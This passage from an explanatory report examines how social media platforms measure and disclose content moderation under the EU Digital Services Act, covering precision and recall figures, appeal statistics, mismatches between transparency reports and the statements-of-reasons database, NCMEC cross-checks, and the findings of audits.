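| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
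| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 63–86% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |
| TikTok | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 | about 96% |
| X | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

Facebook's accuracy can't be exactly 1, because a recall of 0.52 means its software missed 48% of the violations in the test. But the missed posts would barely lower accuracy if violations were rare in the test set, as they are on the invented platform.

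The same reasoning gives a rough idea of what each company tested. If accuracy (*A*), precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) all come from one set of posts, the share of that set that broke a rule is:

Share of violations = (1 − *A*) ÷ (1 − *R* + *R*(1 − *P*) ÷ *P*)

The numerator is the share of all decisions that were wrong. The denominator is the number of mistakes (missed posts plus wrongly removed posts) per violation in the set. For the invented company, the formula correctly gives 0.2%.

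For TikTok, the calculation implies that about 96% of the test set broke the rules. A sample of ordinary uploads would not contain that many violations, so TikTok probably tested its software mainly on posts it already had reason to suspect. Recall measured this way leaves out violations that never aroused suspicion. X, Pinterest and YouTube's ads business also seem to have used test sets full of violations, and all reported recall above 0.9. Violations seem to have been rare in the test sets for Facebook, Instagram and YouTube's user content, which had the three lowest recalls. Facebook's recall of 0.52, compared with TikTok's 0.94, is therefore no evidence that Facebook enforces its rules less thoroughly.

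The calculation has limits. A company may have averaged its figures over several tools or taken them from different samples. Snapchat must have done something like this, or defined accuracy in its own way, because precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.95 on a single set of posts can't produce accuracy below about 0.89. Readers also can't tell from the numbers who labelled the posts or how the company chose them.

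YouTube's recall for user content, 0.0015, would mean that its software caught three of every 2,000 violations. That is hard to believe as a measure of YouTube's whole automated system. YouTube reported nearly 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content in the EU in those six months. If only a tenth of them were correct automatic removals, a recall of 0.0015 would imply 2 billion violations. More likely, YouTube compared what a narrow tool caught with a very broad set of violations. The gap between user content and ads may therefore reflect how YouTube ran the two tests more than how it treats users and advertisers.

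### Which violations count

Before the template existed, Wei and colleagues identified several points that the law leaves open. A company could measure its software's accuracy against the law or against its own rules. Its own rules are more practical because moderators already have guidelines for applying them, whereas some questions of illegality need a lawyer or even a court. The company could test all visible content or only content that users had reported as illegal. It could count posts, comments or videos, but on Snapchat, where most content isn't public, counting views might make more sense.

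The choice of test set alone can change recall substantially. Suppose users of the invented platform reported 36 violating posts, and the company removed 27 of them. Suppose its software flagged another 1,000, and the company removed 873 of those.

| What the company treats as all violations | Violations | Removed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every violating post on the platform | 20,000 | 900 | 4.5% |
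| Violating posts that users reported | 36 | 27 | 75% |
| Violating posts that its software flagged | 1,000 | 873 | 87% |

The smaller sets are still useful. For example, a company has a legal duty to deal with reports of illegal content, so its recall on reported posts is worth knowing. But only the 4.5% figure measures how much of the rule-breaking the company catches.

### Estimating recall properly

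To estimate recall across a whole platform, a company needs to know how many violations it removed and how many are still up. Labeling a random sample of removed posts is enough to estimate the number removed. With 400 labeled posts, the invented company could estimate its 90% precision to within about three points.

The number still up is harder to estimate because violations are so rare among the posts that remain. For an estimate within 20% of the true share, at 95% confidence, the number of labels is roughly:

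Labels needed = 96 × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

Wei and colleagues calculate that a company would need about 9,500 labels if *p*, the share of remaining posts that break a rule, were 1%, and about 96,000 if it were 0.1%.

On the invented platform, 19,100 of the 9,999,000 remaining posts (0.19%) violate a rule, so the company would need about 50,000 labels. It could then estimate that its recall is between about 3.8% and 5.6%. The annotator in Wei and colleagues' study labelled about 600 comments an hour. At that pace, 50,000 would take 84 hours, which a large company can easily manage once. Separate estimates for all 24 official EU languages would take about 2,000 hours. Each further rule that needed its own estimate would add to that, and videos would take longer to label than comments.

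Stratified sampling, which YouTube uses to estimate prevalence, reduces the number of labels needed here too. A company groups the posts that stayed up by classifier score, and reviewers label a small pilot sample from each group. The results show where more labels will reduce the uncertainty most. Suppose the invented company's classifier placed 80% of the missed violations among the riskiest 100,000 posts. The company could label about 2,200 of those posts and 11,800 of the rest. Those 14,000 labels would give the same precision as 50,000 random ones.

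Wei and colleagues tested the method on the news comments that their ten-word filter had left up. Of these, 4.1% were toxic. A random sample needed 2,247 labels to estimate that share to within 20%. The method needed about 940 with a language model as the classifier, eight groups and 50 pilot labels per group. It needed about 1,240 with a much simpler classifier that looked only at individual words.

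They then tried it on Reddit, estimating what share of personal attacks moderators had removed from six forums in December 2022. The savings were smaller, between 15% and 42%, possibly because they had trained the classifier on a different forum. They estimated that moderators had removed about 10% of personal attacks in r/politics and 13% in r/AskReddit, but 84% in r/legaladvice.

All six results are upper limits, because the researchers couldn't see the removed comments and assumed that every one had been a personal attack. That assumption is especially doubtful for r/legaladvice, whose moderators also delete many comments for being off topic. The estimates also combine human and automated removals, while the DSA requires figures only for automated tools. Even so, a few academics with limited data came closer to measuring enforcement on these forums than a figure from a company's hand-picked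 test set would. Wei and colleagues suggest that legislators extend this requirement to all of a company's moderation.

### Who appeals

Companies that don't publish precision often publish appeal results instead. The reversal rate is the share of appeals in which the company changes its decision. It depends as much on who appeals as on how many mistakes the company makes.

The invented company removed 1,000 posts, 100 of them (10%) by mistake. In the table, the company is assumed to decide every appeal correctly.

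| Who appeals | Appeals | Posts restored | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of the 100 wronged users and 10 of the other 900 | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 40 of the 100 wronged users and 360 of the other 900 | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| 5 of the 100 wronged users and 95 of the other 900 | 100 | 5 | 5% |

The reversal rate ranges from 5% to 80%, although the company made the same mistakes each time. It matches the true error rate only in the middle row, where wronged users were as likely to appeal as everyone else. Real users are unlikely to behave like that. Davy points out that willingness to appeal varies considerably between people and between groups.

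The number of restored posts is more useful than the rate because it gives a minimum for the number of mistaken removals. If the company restored 40 posts and was right to do so, at least 4% of its removals were mistakes. A sharp change in that number can also be a warning, as when successful appeals over nudity on Meta's platforms more than doubled in late 2024.

Appeals show very little about the 19,100 violating posts that stayed up. Under the DSA, someone who reports a post as illegal can appeal if the company leaves it up, and the Commission's template has a separate line for such complaints. But posts that nobody reported don't lead to appeals. In a 2019 report on Facebook's figures, independent experts wanted the company to publish reversal rates, but warned that these "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy".

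### Appeals Centre Europe

In an ordinary appeal, the company reviews its own decision. The DSA also lets users in the EU take a dispute to an independent body, such as Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which handles cases about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Platforms must consider its decisions but don't have to follow them.

Glismann (2026) summarises the centre's second transparency report in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre received more than 24,000 complaints, about half of them within its remit. It made more than 10,000 decisions but could examine the disputed content in just under 3,000 cases. It disagreed with the platform in more than 1,700 of those cases (59%).

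| Platform's decision | Share the centre judged wrong |
|---|---|
| Left content up, all topics | 63% |
| Left up reported hate speech | 70% |
| Left up reported violence or crime | 75% |
| Removed content, all topics | 52% |
| Removed content about restricted goods and services | 65% |

In the other 7,000 or so cases, the platform didn't supply the content and the user won by default. A default decision shows only that the platform didn't hand over the material, so these cases can't be added to the 1,700 to claim that platforms were wrong 87% of the time. After the centre's first report, in 2025, a YouTube spokesperson said the company withheld content because the centre lacked the privacy safeguards YouTube needed to share user data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*.

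Even the 59% doesn't estimate how often platforms get decisions wrong, because people rarely dispute decisions they think are right. Campaign groups also brought the cases behind more than 1,000 of the hate-speech decisions, and they have reason to pick clear violations. Platforms influence the sample too, because the centre can examine only what they supply. Meta supplied the necessary material in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible complaints about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The centre sided with the user in only about a third of the account cases it could examine.

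For the same reasons, the centre's results can't be used to rank the platforms. The centre disagreed with 83% of TikTok's decisions to leave up reported hate speech and 58% of YouTube's, but TikTok's cases may have been clearer.

The 1,700 decisions are still good evidence that platforms make serious mistakes, both in removing content and in leaving it up, and that these mistakes can remain uncorrected after a user complains. They are also rare examples of an outside body judging content that a platform had been told about and had decided to leave up. Whether platforms then carried out the decisions is more direct evidence about enforcement. Of the more than 1,000 hate-speech decisions in cases brought by campaign groups, the centre knew of only a handful that a platform had carried out.

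### Did Meta halve its mistakes?

Meta justified its January 2025 changes partly by the number of innocent posts it had been removing. It estimated that one to two in ten of its December 2024 removals may have been mistakes, in a passage quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group. Meta later said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by roughly 50% between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. By August 2025, it said the reduction was more than 75% since its efforts began.

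Engadget noted that Meta did not explain how it calculated the 50%. It matters whether Meta meant the number of mistakes or the share of removals that were mistaken, because a company can halve the number of mistakes in very different ways.

| What the invented company does | Removals | Mistakes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1,000 | 100 | 90% | 4.5% |
| Removes half as many posts, no more carefully | 500 | 50 | 90% | 2.3% |
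| Stops making its most doubtful removals | 850 | 50 | 94% | 4.0% |
| Removes as many posts, more carefully | 1,000 | 50 | 95% | 4.8% |

SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that Meta's reduction was a by-product of looking for fewer violations, as in the second row. Meta did remove much less. Spam removals on Facebook fell from 730 million to 366 million over the same two quarters, according to Engadget. Research by the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar, cited by the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science, found that moderation on Instagram in the EU fell by 74% during 2025. If precision stayed the same, a 74% drop in removals would also cut the number of mistakes by 74%.

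None of these figures is specific to the United States, so they can't prove that SMEX is right. Meta did say it was using automated systems in a more targeted way, which should improve precision. It also reported that the prevalence of most types of violation had stayed largely the same. If that is correct, many of the removals it stopped making had done little to protect viewers, and fewer mistakes would benefit users even if most of the reduction came from removing less content.

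In December 2025, Meta first published its precision, the share of removals that were correct, six years after its expert group called for it. In the third quarter of 2025, over 90% of removals on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram were correct, which Meta summarized as about one mistake in ten. Meta had estimated one to two mistakes in ten for December 2024, so the error rate may have halved or hardly changed. A 75% reduction from the earlier rate would have left 2.5–5% of removals mistaken. The global figures neither confirm nor rule out such a reduction in the United States.

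Meta also stated that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything users posted. This figure has the same weakness as accuracy, because nearly all posts are harmless and never at risk of removal. Users produced "hundreds of billions" of items that quarter, and if the total was 200 billion, an error rate just under 0.1% would mean nearly 200 million wrongful removals.

The precision figures are still an advance, because readers can now follow the error rate itself. According to Meta, the rate stayed consistent in the last quarter of 2025, apart from a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. By the end of June 2026, Meta reported average precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These averages cover many rules, so they can hide a much higher error rate for a rule that is hard to apply. They also don't match the precision of 0.96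 and 0.97 that the two platforms reported under the DSA for late 2025, but those figures cover only automated moderation in the EU.

To test the claim about American users, readers would need Meta's precision and number of removals in the United States for the last quarter of 2024. Meta's published precision figures are global and begin three quarters later.

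## Do a platform's own figures agree with each other?

Outsiders can't test Meta's claim about American users, because only Meta has the data. In the EU, they can at least check whether a platform's published figures agree with each other. A platform's statements of reasons in the Transparency Database and its transparency report describe the same decisions, so their totals should match.

If the invented company removed 1,000 posts in the EU, the database should contain 1,000 statements about them. If it contained only 600, either one of the figures would be wrong or they would measure different things.

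Researchers used to make this comparison by hand because every company laid out its report differently. The harmonised reports share a template, which allowed Trujillo and colleagues to automate much of the work. They compared eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with all 630 million statements those platforms sent to the database in the same six months.

### Actions on a platform's own initiative

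Platforms make most moderation decisions on their own initiative, without a notice from a user or an authority. The table covers those decisions for which the platform cited a breach of its own terms. The ratio column is calculated from the study's figures.

| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the report | Report ÷ database | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 0.93 | −0.07 |
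| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | 1.05 | +0.05 |
| YouTube, ads | 48.98 million | 48.25 million | 0.99 | −0.02 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | 1.09 | +0.09 |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 1.5 | +0.43 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | about 27 | +3.30 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | about 29 | +3.36 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | about 180 | +5.19 |
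| X | None | 20.87 million | – | – |

The log-odds in the last column are the natural logarithm of the ratio. For Snapchat, 19.79 million ÷ 0.69 million is about 28.7, whose natural logarithm is 3.36. Zero means the two counts are equal. A positive value means the report has more actions, and a negative value means the database has more. Each doubling of the ratio adds about 0.7, so +0.7 means the report has about twice as many actions as the database, and −0.7 means it has about half as many.

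Facebook's, Instagram's and Pinterest's totals matched to within 10%. YouTube's totals for ads did too, which makes its gap for user content more surprising.

Wrong labels could explain some of the difference where the gaps are larger, but they can't explain most of it. A platform may have sent a statement but recorded it as something other than an own-initiative action. YouTube sent 51.88 million statements in total, of which only about 2.9 million weren't about ads. Even if all of those had been own-initiative actions against user content, YouTube's report would still have contained ten times as many. Snapchat's report contains eight times as many actions as the total number of statements it sent to the database, and LinkedIn's contains over 20 times as many.

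Late filing could explain part of TikTok's gap, since the researchers counted the statements that arrived during the six months. TikTok typically filed about 18 days after a decision, so some of December's decisions would have reached the database in January. If TikTok had been up to date in July and 18 days behind at the end of December, about a tenth of its decisions would have been missing, but the actual shortfall was 35%.

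X has no figure in the database column because it files statements only on illegal content. When a statement is missing, outsiders can't examine the decision. The affected user may still have received an explanation, since a company could notify the user but fail to send a copy to the database.

### Actions that followed a notice

Article 16 of the DSA also lets anyone notify a platform of content they consider illegal. Platforms must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, organisations that a national regulator has recognised as experts in illegal content. Companies should be able to trace these cases easily, because each one starts with a notice.

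| Platform | Article 16 notices: database | Article 16 notices: report | Trusted flaggers: database | Trusted flaggers: report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 186,213 | 155,213 | 809 | 1,116 |
| Instagram | 81,599 | 89,275 | 208 | 476 |
| LinkedIn | 24,570 | 484 | – | – |
| Pinterest | 335 | 1,362 | None | 362 |
| Snapchat | 1,755,538 | 2,961 | 390 | 407 |
| TikTok | 59,412 | 95,993 | 163 | 120 |
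| X | None | 388,095 | None | 922 |
| YouTube | 210,933 | 418,761 | 1 | 84 |

The figures are numbers of actions taken after a notice. Snapchat and LinkedIn have more of these actions in the database than in their reports, although their reports contained far more own-initiative actions than the database did. Snapchat's database count is about 1.8 million, almost 600 times the count of about 3,000 in its report. One possible reason is that Snapchat labelled ordinary user reports as legal notices in the database but not in its transparency report. Facebook and the German authorities had a similar dispute over which user reports count as legal complaints. Whatever the cause, a reader can't tell from these two counts how often Snapchat acts on legal notices.

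Labelling partly explains X's zero. X sent about 220,000 statements, all labelled as following notices of an unspecified kind, so some of the 388,095 actions in its report are probably in the database under that vaguer label. That would still leave about 170,000 actions that X filed after the end of the year or never filed.

### Late statements and the use of software

The DSA requires platforms to send statements "without undue delay". LinkedIn, Pinterest and Snapchat typically sent theirs on the day of the decision, Facebook and Instagram within a day, and YouTube after a day. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days and X's was 30.9 days. These delays run from the decision to when the statement arrives, so they don't measure how quickly X removes illegal posts. X sent nothing on 52 of the 184 days, mostly early in the period, so anyone who consulted the database during a crisis that summer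 might have found no recent records from X.

The two sources also differ on how much moderation is automated. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated. When Trujillo and colleagues combined partly and fully automated decisions, Facebook's two sources roughly matched, which suggests that the difference is mainly in what "fully" means. Pinterest's report still showed a far higher level of automation than its statements did.

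YouTube's figures for ads show that similar totals can hide a disagreement about how decisions were made. The two counts differ by less than 2%, but the shares of automated decisions differ greatly. The difference is 1.5 on Cohen's *h*, which measures the gap between two percentages on a scale from 0 to about 3.14. Shares of 16% and 84% would give the same value.

X marked almost all its statements as involving no software and dated almost every decision to the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible. Nearly all the statements also described the content as synthetic media, a category meant for material such as AI-generated images.

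### Which problems are new?

Most of these problems date from the database's first months. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) examined the 353 million statements that the same eight platforms sent in its first 100 days, from September 2023. X had already marked every statement as manual and every decision as same-day, although according to its transparency report, software had carried out 74% of its actions against accounts. According to Facebook's and Instagram's reports, software had made 94% and 98% of their content removals, yet neither platform had marked any statement as fully automated. The researchers suggested that Meta might have chosen "partially automated" because people check the software's accuracy, but they disagreed with that choice because nobody takes part in the individual decision.

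X's totals didn't match either. X reported 2.05 million actions over 54 days and sent 466,400 statements to the database over 100 days. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) repeats this contrast as if both figures covered the same period, but the two periods overlapped by less than four weeks. Daily averages are fairer and show a larger gap, with about 38,000 actions a day in the report and 4,700 statements a day in the database.

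Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million statements from the first four months. They judged X's data unreliable and left it out of their comparison of how quickly platforms act. They also found that none of the eight platforms had recorded the language of the content it moderated. Outsiders therefore can't use the statements to check the accuracy figures for automated moderation that platforms must now report for each language.

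*A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) found little improvement a year after the launch. It covers 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024, a period that included the European Parliament elections. X still described 99% of its recent decisions as manual. Platforms had put 42.7% of statements in the vague category "scope of platform service" during the first 100 days, and still put 41.0% there in the last 100 days of the study. On one day in May 2024, TikTok sent over 12,000 statements with impossible dates, which showed content being moderated before it was published. These were only about 0.1% of that day's statements, but a basic date check would have caught them.

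*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the study, also compared the statements with another document the DSA requires, the yearly assessment of the risks a service creates. It found that Facebook, Instagram and YouTube had described the most measures to protect the elections in their assessments, and that TikTok had described new automated measures made specifically for them. Yet the statements showed no clear change in moderation before, during or after the vote.

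Platforms may still have acted against election material as promised, but filed the decisions under vague labels. The one clear exception was LinkedIn, which removed a batch of comments in September 2024 and labelled them as harmful to civic debate or elections. Researchers could identify that action only because of the specific label.

Some platforms' figures now agree more closely. In 2023, software made 45% of TikTok's removals, excluding ads, according to its report, but 95% according to the database. By late 2025, TikTok's two figures for automation were fairly close. Snapchat had credited hundreds of statements to trusted flaggers before any regulator had appointed one, apparently because it ran its own programme under the same name. Its two counts of trusted-flagger actions now nearly match. Pinterest, by contrast, was the most consistent platform in the 100-day study but had the largest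 discrepancy over automation in late 2025.

### Instagram's account terminations

Facebook and Instagram did well in the comparison for late 2025, but Instagram's earlier figures were much less consistent. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compared the number of accounts Instagram said it had terminated in its first four DSA reports with the number in the database.

| Instagram's report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database |
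|---|---|---|
| First | 9,506,546 | 109,919 |
| Second | 15,360,549 | 9,041,495 |
| Third | 17,991,379 | 12,560,641 |
| Fourth | 18,462,723 | 23,721,798 |

The first row means little, because the database opened only days before that reporting period ended. Instagram could have failed to file statements for about a third of its terminations in the next two periods, but that wouldn't explain the fourth, when the database contained 5 million more than the report. Instagram may also have counted differently in the two places. Its reports used the term "account terminations", while its statements used "account restrictions", which could also cover milder penalties.

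Instagram's risk assessment for 2024 supports a technical explanation. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, Instagram acknowledged in it that its internal figures and the DSA templates did not always match, and that it produced some statements afterwards from logs instead of directly from the moderation process. Instagram's auditor also questioned whether anyone could confirm that the statements were complete.

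Sekwenz and colleagues also checked whether the numbers within each report added up. In the first report, Instagram gave a total of 76.3 million removals, but the categories it listed came to only 4.9 million. The total included unspecified "other violations", so this wasn't necessarily an arithmetic error. Much of the difference may have been spam, which the first report did not list separately. In the second report, spam made up 29.6 million of the 37 million removals. By the fourth, only about 2% of the total was unexplained.

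### Checking child-abuse figures against an outside count

A company compiles both its transparency report and its statements of reasons, so one internal error could affect both. A figure from an independent organisation is a stronger check. American law requires online companies to report the child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which publishes the number of reports it receives from each company. If the company also publishes how many it sent, the two numbers should match.

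*Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), by an independent researcher and former Facebook engineer, used this comparison in what it calls a "scrappy audit", which needs only public data and an ordinary computer. Of 16 platforms surveyed, 11 published figures on the sexual exploitation of minors, but only five gave a number that could be compared with NCMEC's.

| Company | Year | Reports sent, according to the company | Reports received, according to NCMEC | Difference |
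|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and YouTube (combined) | 2022 | 2,174,319 | 2,174,548 | 0.01% |
| Snap | 2022 | 550,755 | 551,086 | 0.06% |
| Reddit | 2022 | 52,592 | 52,592 | 0% |
| Pinterest | 2021 | 2,684 | 2,283 | 15% |
| Pinterest | 2022 | 32,964 | 34,310 | 4% |

The counts from Google, YouTube, Snap and Reddit agreed with NCMEC's, but Pinterest's did not. The comparison alone can't show whether Pinterest or NCMEC miscounted. The researcher blamed Pinterest because NCMEC's counts agreed with those of the other companies. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive.

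Facebook, Instagram and TikTok did not publish the number of reports they sent to NCMEC, so the researcher instead checked whether their figures for earlier periods stayed the same from one data file to the next. Between two of Meta's files from 2022, 113 of 2,633 figures changed, some for periods almost two years earlier. TikTok's files were also inconsistent, partly because it had renamed and reorganised its categories. All three platforms failed. Across both tests, only four of the eight platforms that could be checked passed.

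That result combines two tests. The first compares a company's figures with NCMEC's own record of what it received, so it involves an outside organisation. The second, which covered many topics besides child abuse, is weaker because a company can fail it by correcting an honest mistake. Corrections are desirable if the company explains them, as Google does in its log of revisions to YouTube's figures. But Meta's old figures changed in file after file, by about 4% each quarter, which is hard to explain as occasional corrections. The changes almost stopped in early 2023, shortly before the European Commission designated Facebook and Instagram as very large platforms. The researcher thought the timing suggested that the DSA had prompted Meta to handle its data more carefully.

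Even an exact match with NCMEC shows only that the company counted its reports correctly, not how much abuse material it missed.

### What a mismatch can prove

When two figures that should match differ, either at least one is wrong or they measure different things. The difference doesn't show which figure to trust. Trujillo and colleagues found that the reports were generally more complete than the database. X's report was far more detailed and consistent than its statements, possibly because separate teams prepared them. That is a reason to prefer the report, though it could contain mistakes too.

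A company can produce mismatched figures for several innocent reasons. Suppose the invented company bans a spammer, which also removes the spammer's 500 posts. It could count this as one action against the account, or as 501 actions by including each post. If the team writing the report used the first method and the engineers sending statements used the second, both counts would be correct but they would differ by a factor of 501. The teams could also assign the same decision to different periods if one used the date of the removal and the other used the date of the statement.

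The database's categories also overlap. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the catch-all category for other breaches of a company's terms includes nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories such as the protection of minors. Anything a company's terms forbid could fit the catch-all, so two employees could label the same removal differently and both be right. Ranucci and colleagues also used a language model to sort the rules of 31 services into the database's categories, and 21% of the labels it assigned were the catch-all. A human check found many of the model's labels doubtful, so the overlap in the official list is better evidence of the problem than the 21% figure.

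These explanations make deliberate concealment less likely, but they don't make the figures more useful. If nobody outside YouTube can tell why one count of its actions against user content is about 180 times the other, neither count is a sound basis for judging how much the company moderates. Innocent explanations are also less convincing for X's supposedly manual decisions, because the mismatch there has continued for two years after researchers first described it.

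Agreement between the two sources is limited evidence that they are accurate, because both can contain the same error. If the invented company's software failed to log 300 of its 1,000 removals, and the company used the same log for its report and its statements, both would show 700 removals. Comparing them would not reveal the 300 missing removals or the 19,100 violating posts that the company left up.

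### Automatic checks and internal records

The European Commission met with the very large platforms, the largest search engines and national regulators on 2 December 2026 to discuss these problems. According to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, participants talked about the format of the reports, the category labels, data quality and inconsistencies in how companies apply the two reporting systems. They said they were committed to publishing the most accurate data possible. The Commission's account does not single out any platform or announce new requirements or deadlines.

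Trujillo and colleagues propose using software to check every harmonised report against the Commission's template before publication. Such a check would have caught several mistakes in the first reports. X reported more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total, TikTok used the wrong codes for seven languages, and YouTube supplied a link to a PDF where the template required user numbers. The researchers also suggest registering a digital fingerprint of each file, so that readers could tell if a company later altered it. They recommend clearer definitions for terms that companies interpret differently, such as "partially automated", because software can't detect a misunderstanding in a file that follows the template.

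*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposes two further checks. In the first, software would recalculate each total in a report from the statements in the database and flag any difference. Regulators could use it to find differences that need an explanation, and companies could run it before publishing. If Snapchat had done so, it would have noticed that its two counts of actions after Article 16 notices differed by more than 1.7 million. The researchers acknowledge that this check would test only whether a company's figures agree with each other, since the company supplies both sets.

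The second check would compare the statements with the platform's internal records. Regulators or approved researchers would use their rights under the DSA to obtain the moderated content and its history, work out what statement each decision should have produced, and look for that statement in the database. This could reveal actions that the platform left out of both its report and its statements, if it handed over complete records.

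## What have auditors and regulators found when they checked?

Auditors are among the few outsiders who can compare a platform's published figures with its internal records, because the companies that hire them give them access. Regulators can demand some of the same information by law.

### What an audit tests

In an assurance audit, an independent firm checks a company's statement against agreed criteria. For a transparency report, the criteria are mainly the definitions of the figures. In substantive testing, an auditor of the invented company would read its definition of a removal, recalculate the total from its logs, and check whether a sample of removed posts appears there. The auditor could also test the company's controls, which are procedures meant to prevent errors, such as an alert when the logs don't match the moderation software. Either kind of test might reveal that the software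 had failed to log 300 removals. Neither would reveal the 19,100 violating posts that stayed up, because no figure in the report is supposed to include them, or check whether the proactive rate measures enforcement.

Auditors also disregard errors they consider immaterial, meaning too small to mislead anyone, and their choice of threshold can matter. Suppose the invented company left its 30 user-reported removals out of the report. The takedown count would be only 3% too low, which an auditor with a 5% threshold might accept, but the reported proactive rate would rise from 97% to 100%.

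Audits also differ in how much certainty they offer. Zornetta (2026) explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that an auditor who gives reasonable assurance states, with high but not absolute certainty, that the information is materially correct. An auditor who gives limited assurance states only that they found no evidence of a material error. The DSA requires reasonable assurance, which is unusually demanding for anything other than financial accounts.

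### Facebook's advisers and EY

Facebook arranged the first outside review of its enforcement figures in 2018, though it was not an audit in this sense. The company set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group, whose members were experts in fields such as statistics, criminology and governance, and gave them confidential details of how it sampled and labelled content. In its 2019 report, which a Facebook research manager summarised (Plumb, in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*), the group judged prevalence, content actioned and the proactive rate to be reasonable measures. It also considered Facebook's checks on its reviewers' accuracy well designed, "if executed as described". That condition suggests that the group assessed descriptions of Facebook's methods and did not verify the results.

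The group approved of Facebook's existing metrics but also asked for more data. It compared prevalence with crime statistics, which cover the crimes police know about, estimates of those they don't, and the numbers of victims and offenders. Facebook published far less. The group's 15 recommendations included reporting prevalence by region and counting removals and warning screens separately. Facebook added figures on appeals and restored posts, but considered a few recommendations unfeasible.

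Facebook then committed to a formal outside audit of its enforcement metrics (Sarang, 2020, *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*) and chose the accounting firm EY in 2021. EY examined the figures for the last quarter of that year. It inspected records, recalculated figures, questioned staff and assessed the company's controls. According to Meta (2022), one control was to compute each metric at least twice, using separate programs, and compare the results.

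EY concluded in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) that the metrics were "fairly stated, in all material respects", judged by criteria that Meta had specified. For example, Meta's rules count the removal of a Facebook post with four photos as five pieces of content, one for each photo and one for the post, so an auditor applying those rules would object to a count of one.

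EY said it gave no assurance about how Meta identified, labelled or acted on violating content. It also warned that different but acceptable measurement techniques can give materially different results. Meta acted on 1.2 billion pieces of spam on Facebook that quarter and restored 54.1 million, although users appealed only about 21,600 times. EY's opinion is good evidence that Meta counted these items correctly, but it doesn't explain why Meta reversed so many decisions or show how many other mistakes it never reversed.

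When Meta published the results of EY's assessment in May 2022, Sarang wrote in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* that "no company should grade its own homework". EY independently checked Meta's calculations, but Meta had decided what to calculate. Meta also committed then to reporting the accuracy of its decisions, but it did not publish its precision until December 2025.

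### How auditors reach an opinion under the DSA

The DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo yearly audits. The auditor gives a separate conclusion on each of the company's duties, including the duty to publish transparency reports.

| Conclusion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | The company complied |
| Positive with comments | The company complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the benchmark |
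| Negative | The company did not comply |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not reach a conclusion |

One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If a company had an independent 6% chance of failing each of 50 duties, it would fail at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.94⁵⁰). A negative overall opinion is therefore weak evidence that a company performs badly.

Auditors must check that transparency reports contain no material errors or omissions that would make them misleading. But according to Zornetta, EU rules don't define a material error or provide standard benchmarks, so auditors often use the company's own. For example, YouTube must send statements of reasons "without undue delay", which it took to mean within four days. YouTube's auditor found that 14% of the statements missed that deadline. If YouTube had chosen a much longer deadline, the same statements might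 have passed.

After an unfavourable opinion, a company has a month to report how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and proposes another way to comply.

### What the first DSA auditors found

The first audits covered 19 services and came out in late 2024. Zornetta reports that about a third of them did not fully meet the basic duty to report on moderation.

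| Service | Problem |
|---|---|
| Zalando | Published figures differed from those the auditor got by applying Zalando's own method to its internal data |
| Booking.com | Published the wrong number of government orders about unsafe or illegal products |
| LinkedIn | Had no documented list of the systems and steps behind its report, so the auditor couldn't verify it |
| Facebook and Instagram | Left out restrictions on users' earnings, and miscalculated figures about moderators in two reports |
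| X | Left out error rates for automated moderation and the grounds for users' complaints |
| Google's platforms | Combined some suspension figures for several services |

Most of these problems are omissions, and a careful reader could have noticed some of them without an auditor. Auditors needed inside access to find the problems at Zalando and LinkedIn. Zalando's numbers didn't match what its own method should have produced. LinkedIn's numbers may have been right, but the company couldn't show how it had produced them.

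Eight of the 17 platforms (the other two services were search engines) also did not get a clean audit result on their figures about human moderators. Snapchat and YouTube didn't give accuracy rates for each language, and Amazon organised its data by national store rather than by language. X refused a live discussion with its auditor about moderators' qualifications and language skills. These gaps make it harder to tell whether a company can enforce its rules equally well in, say, Estonian and English.

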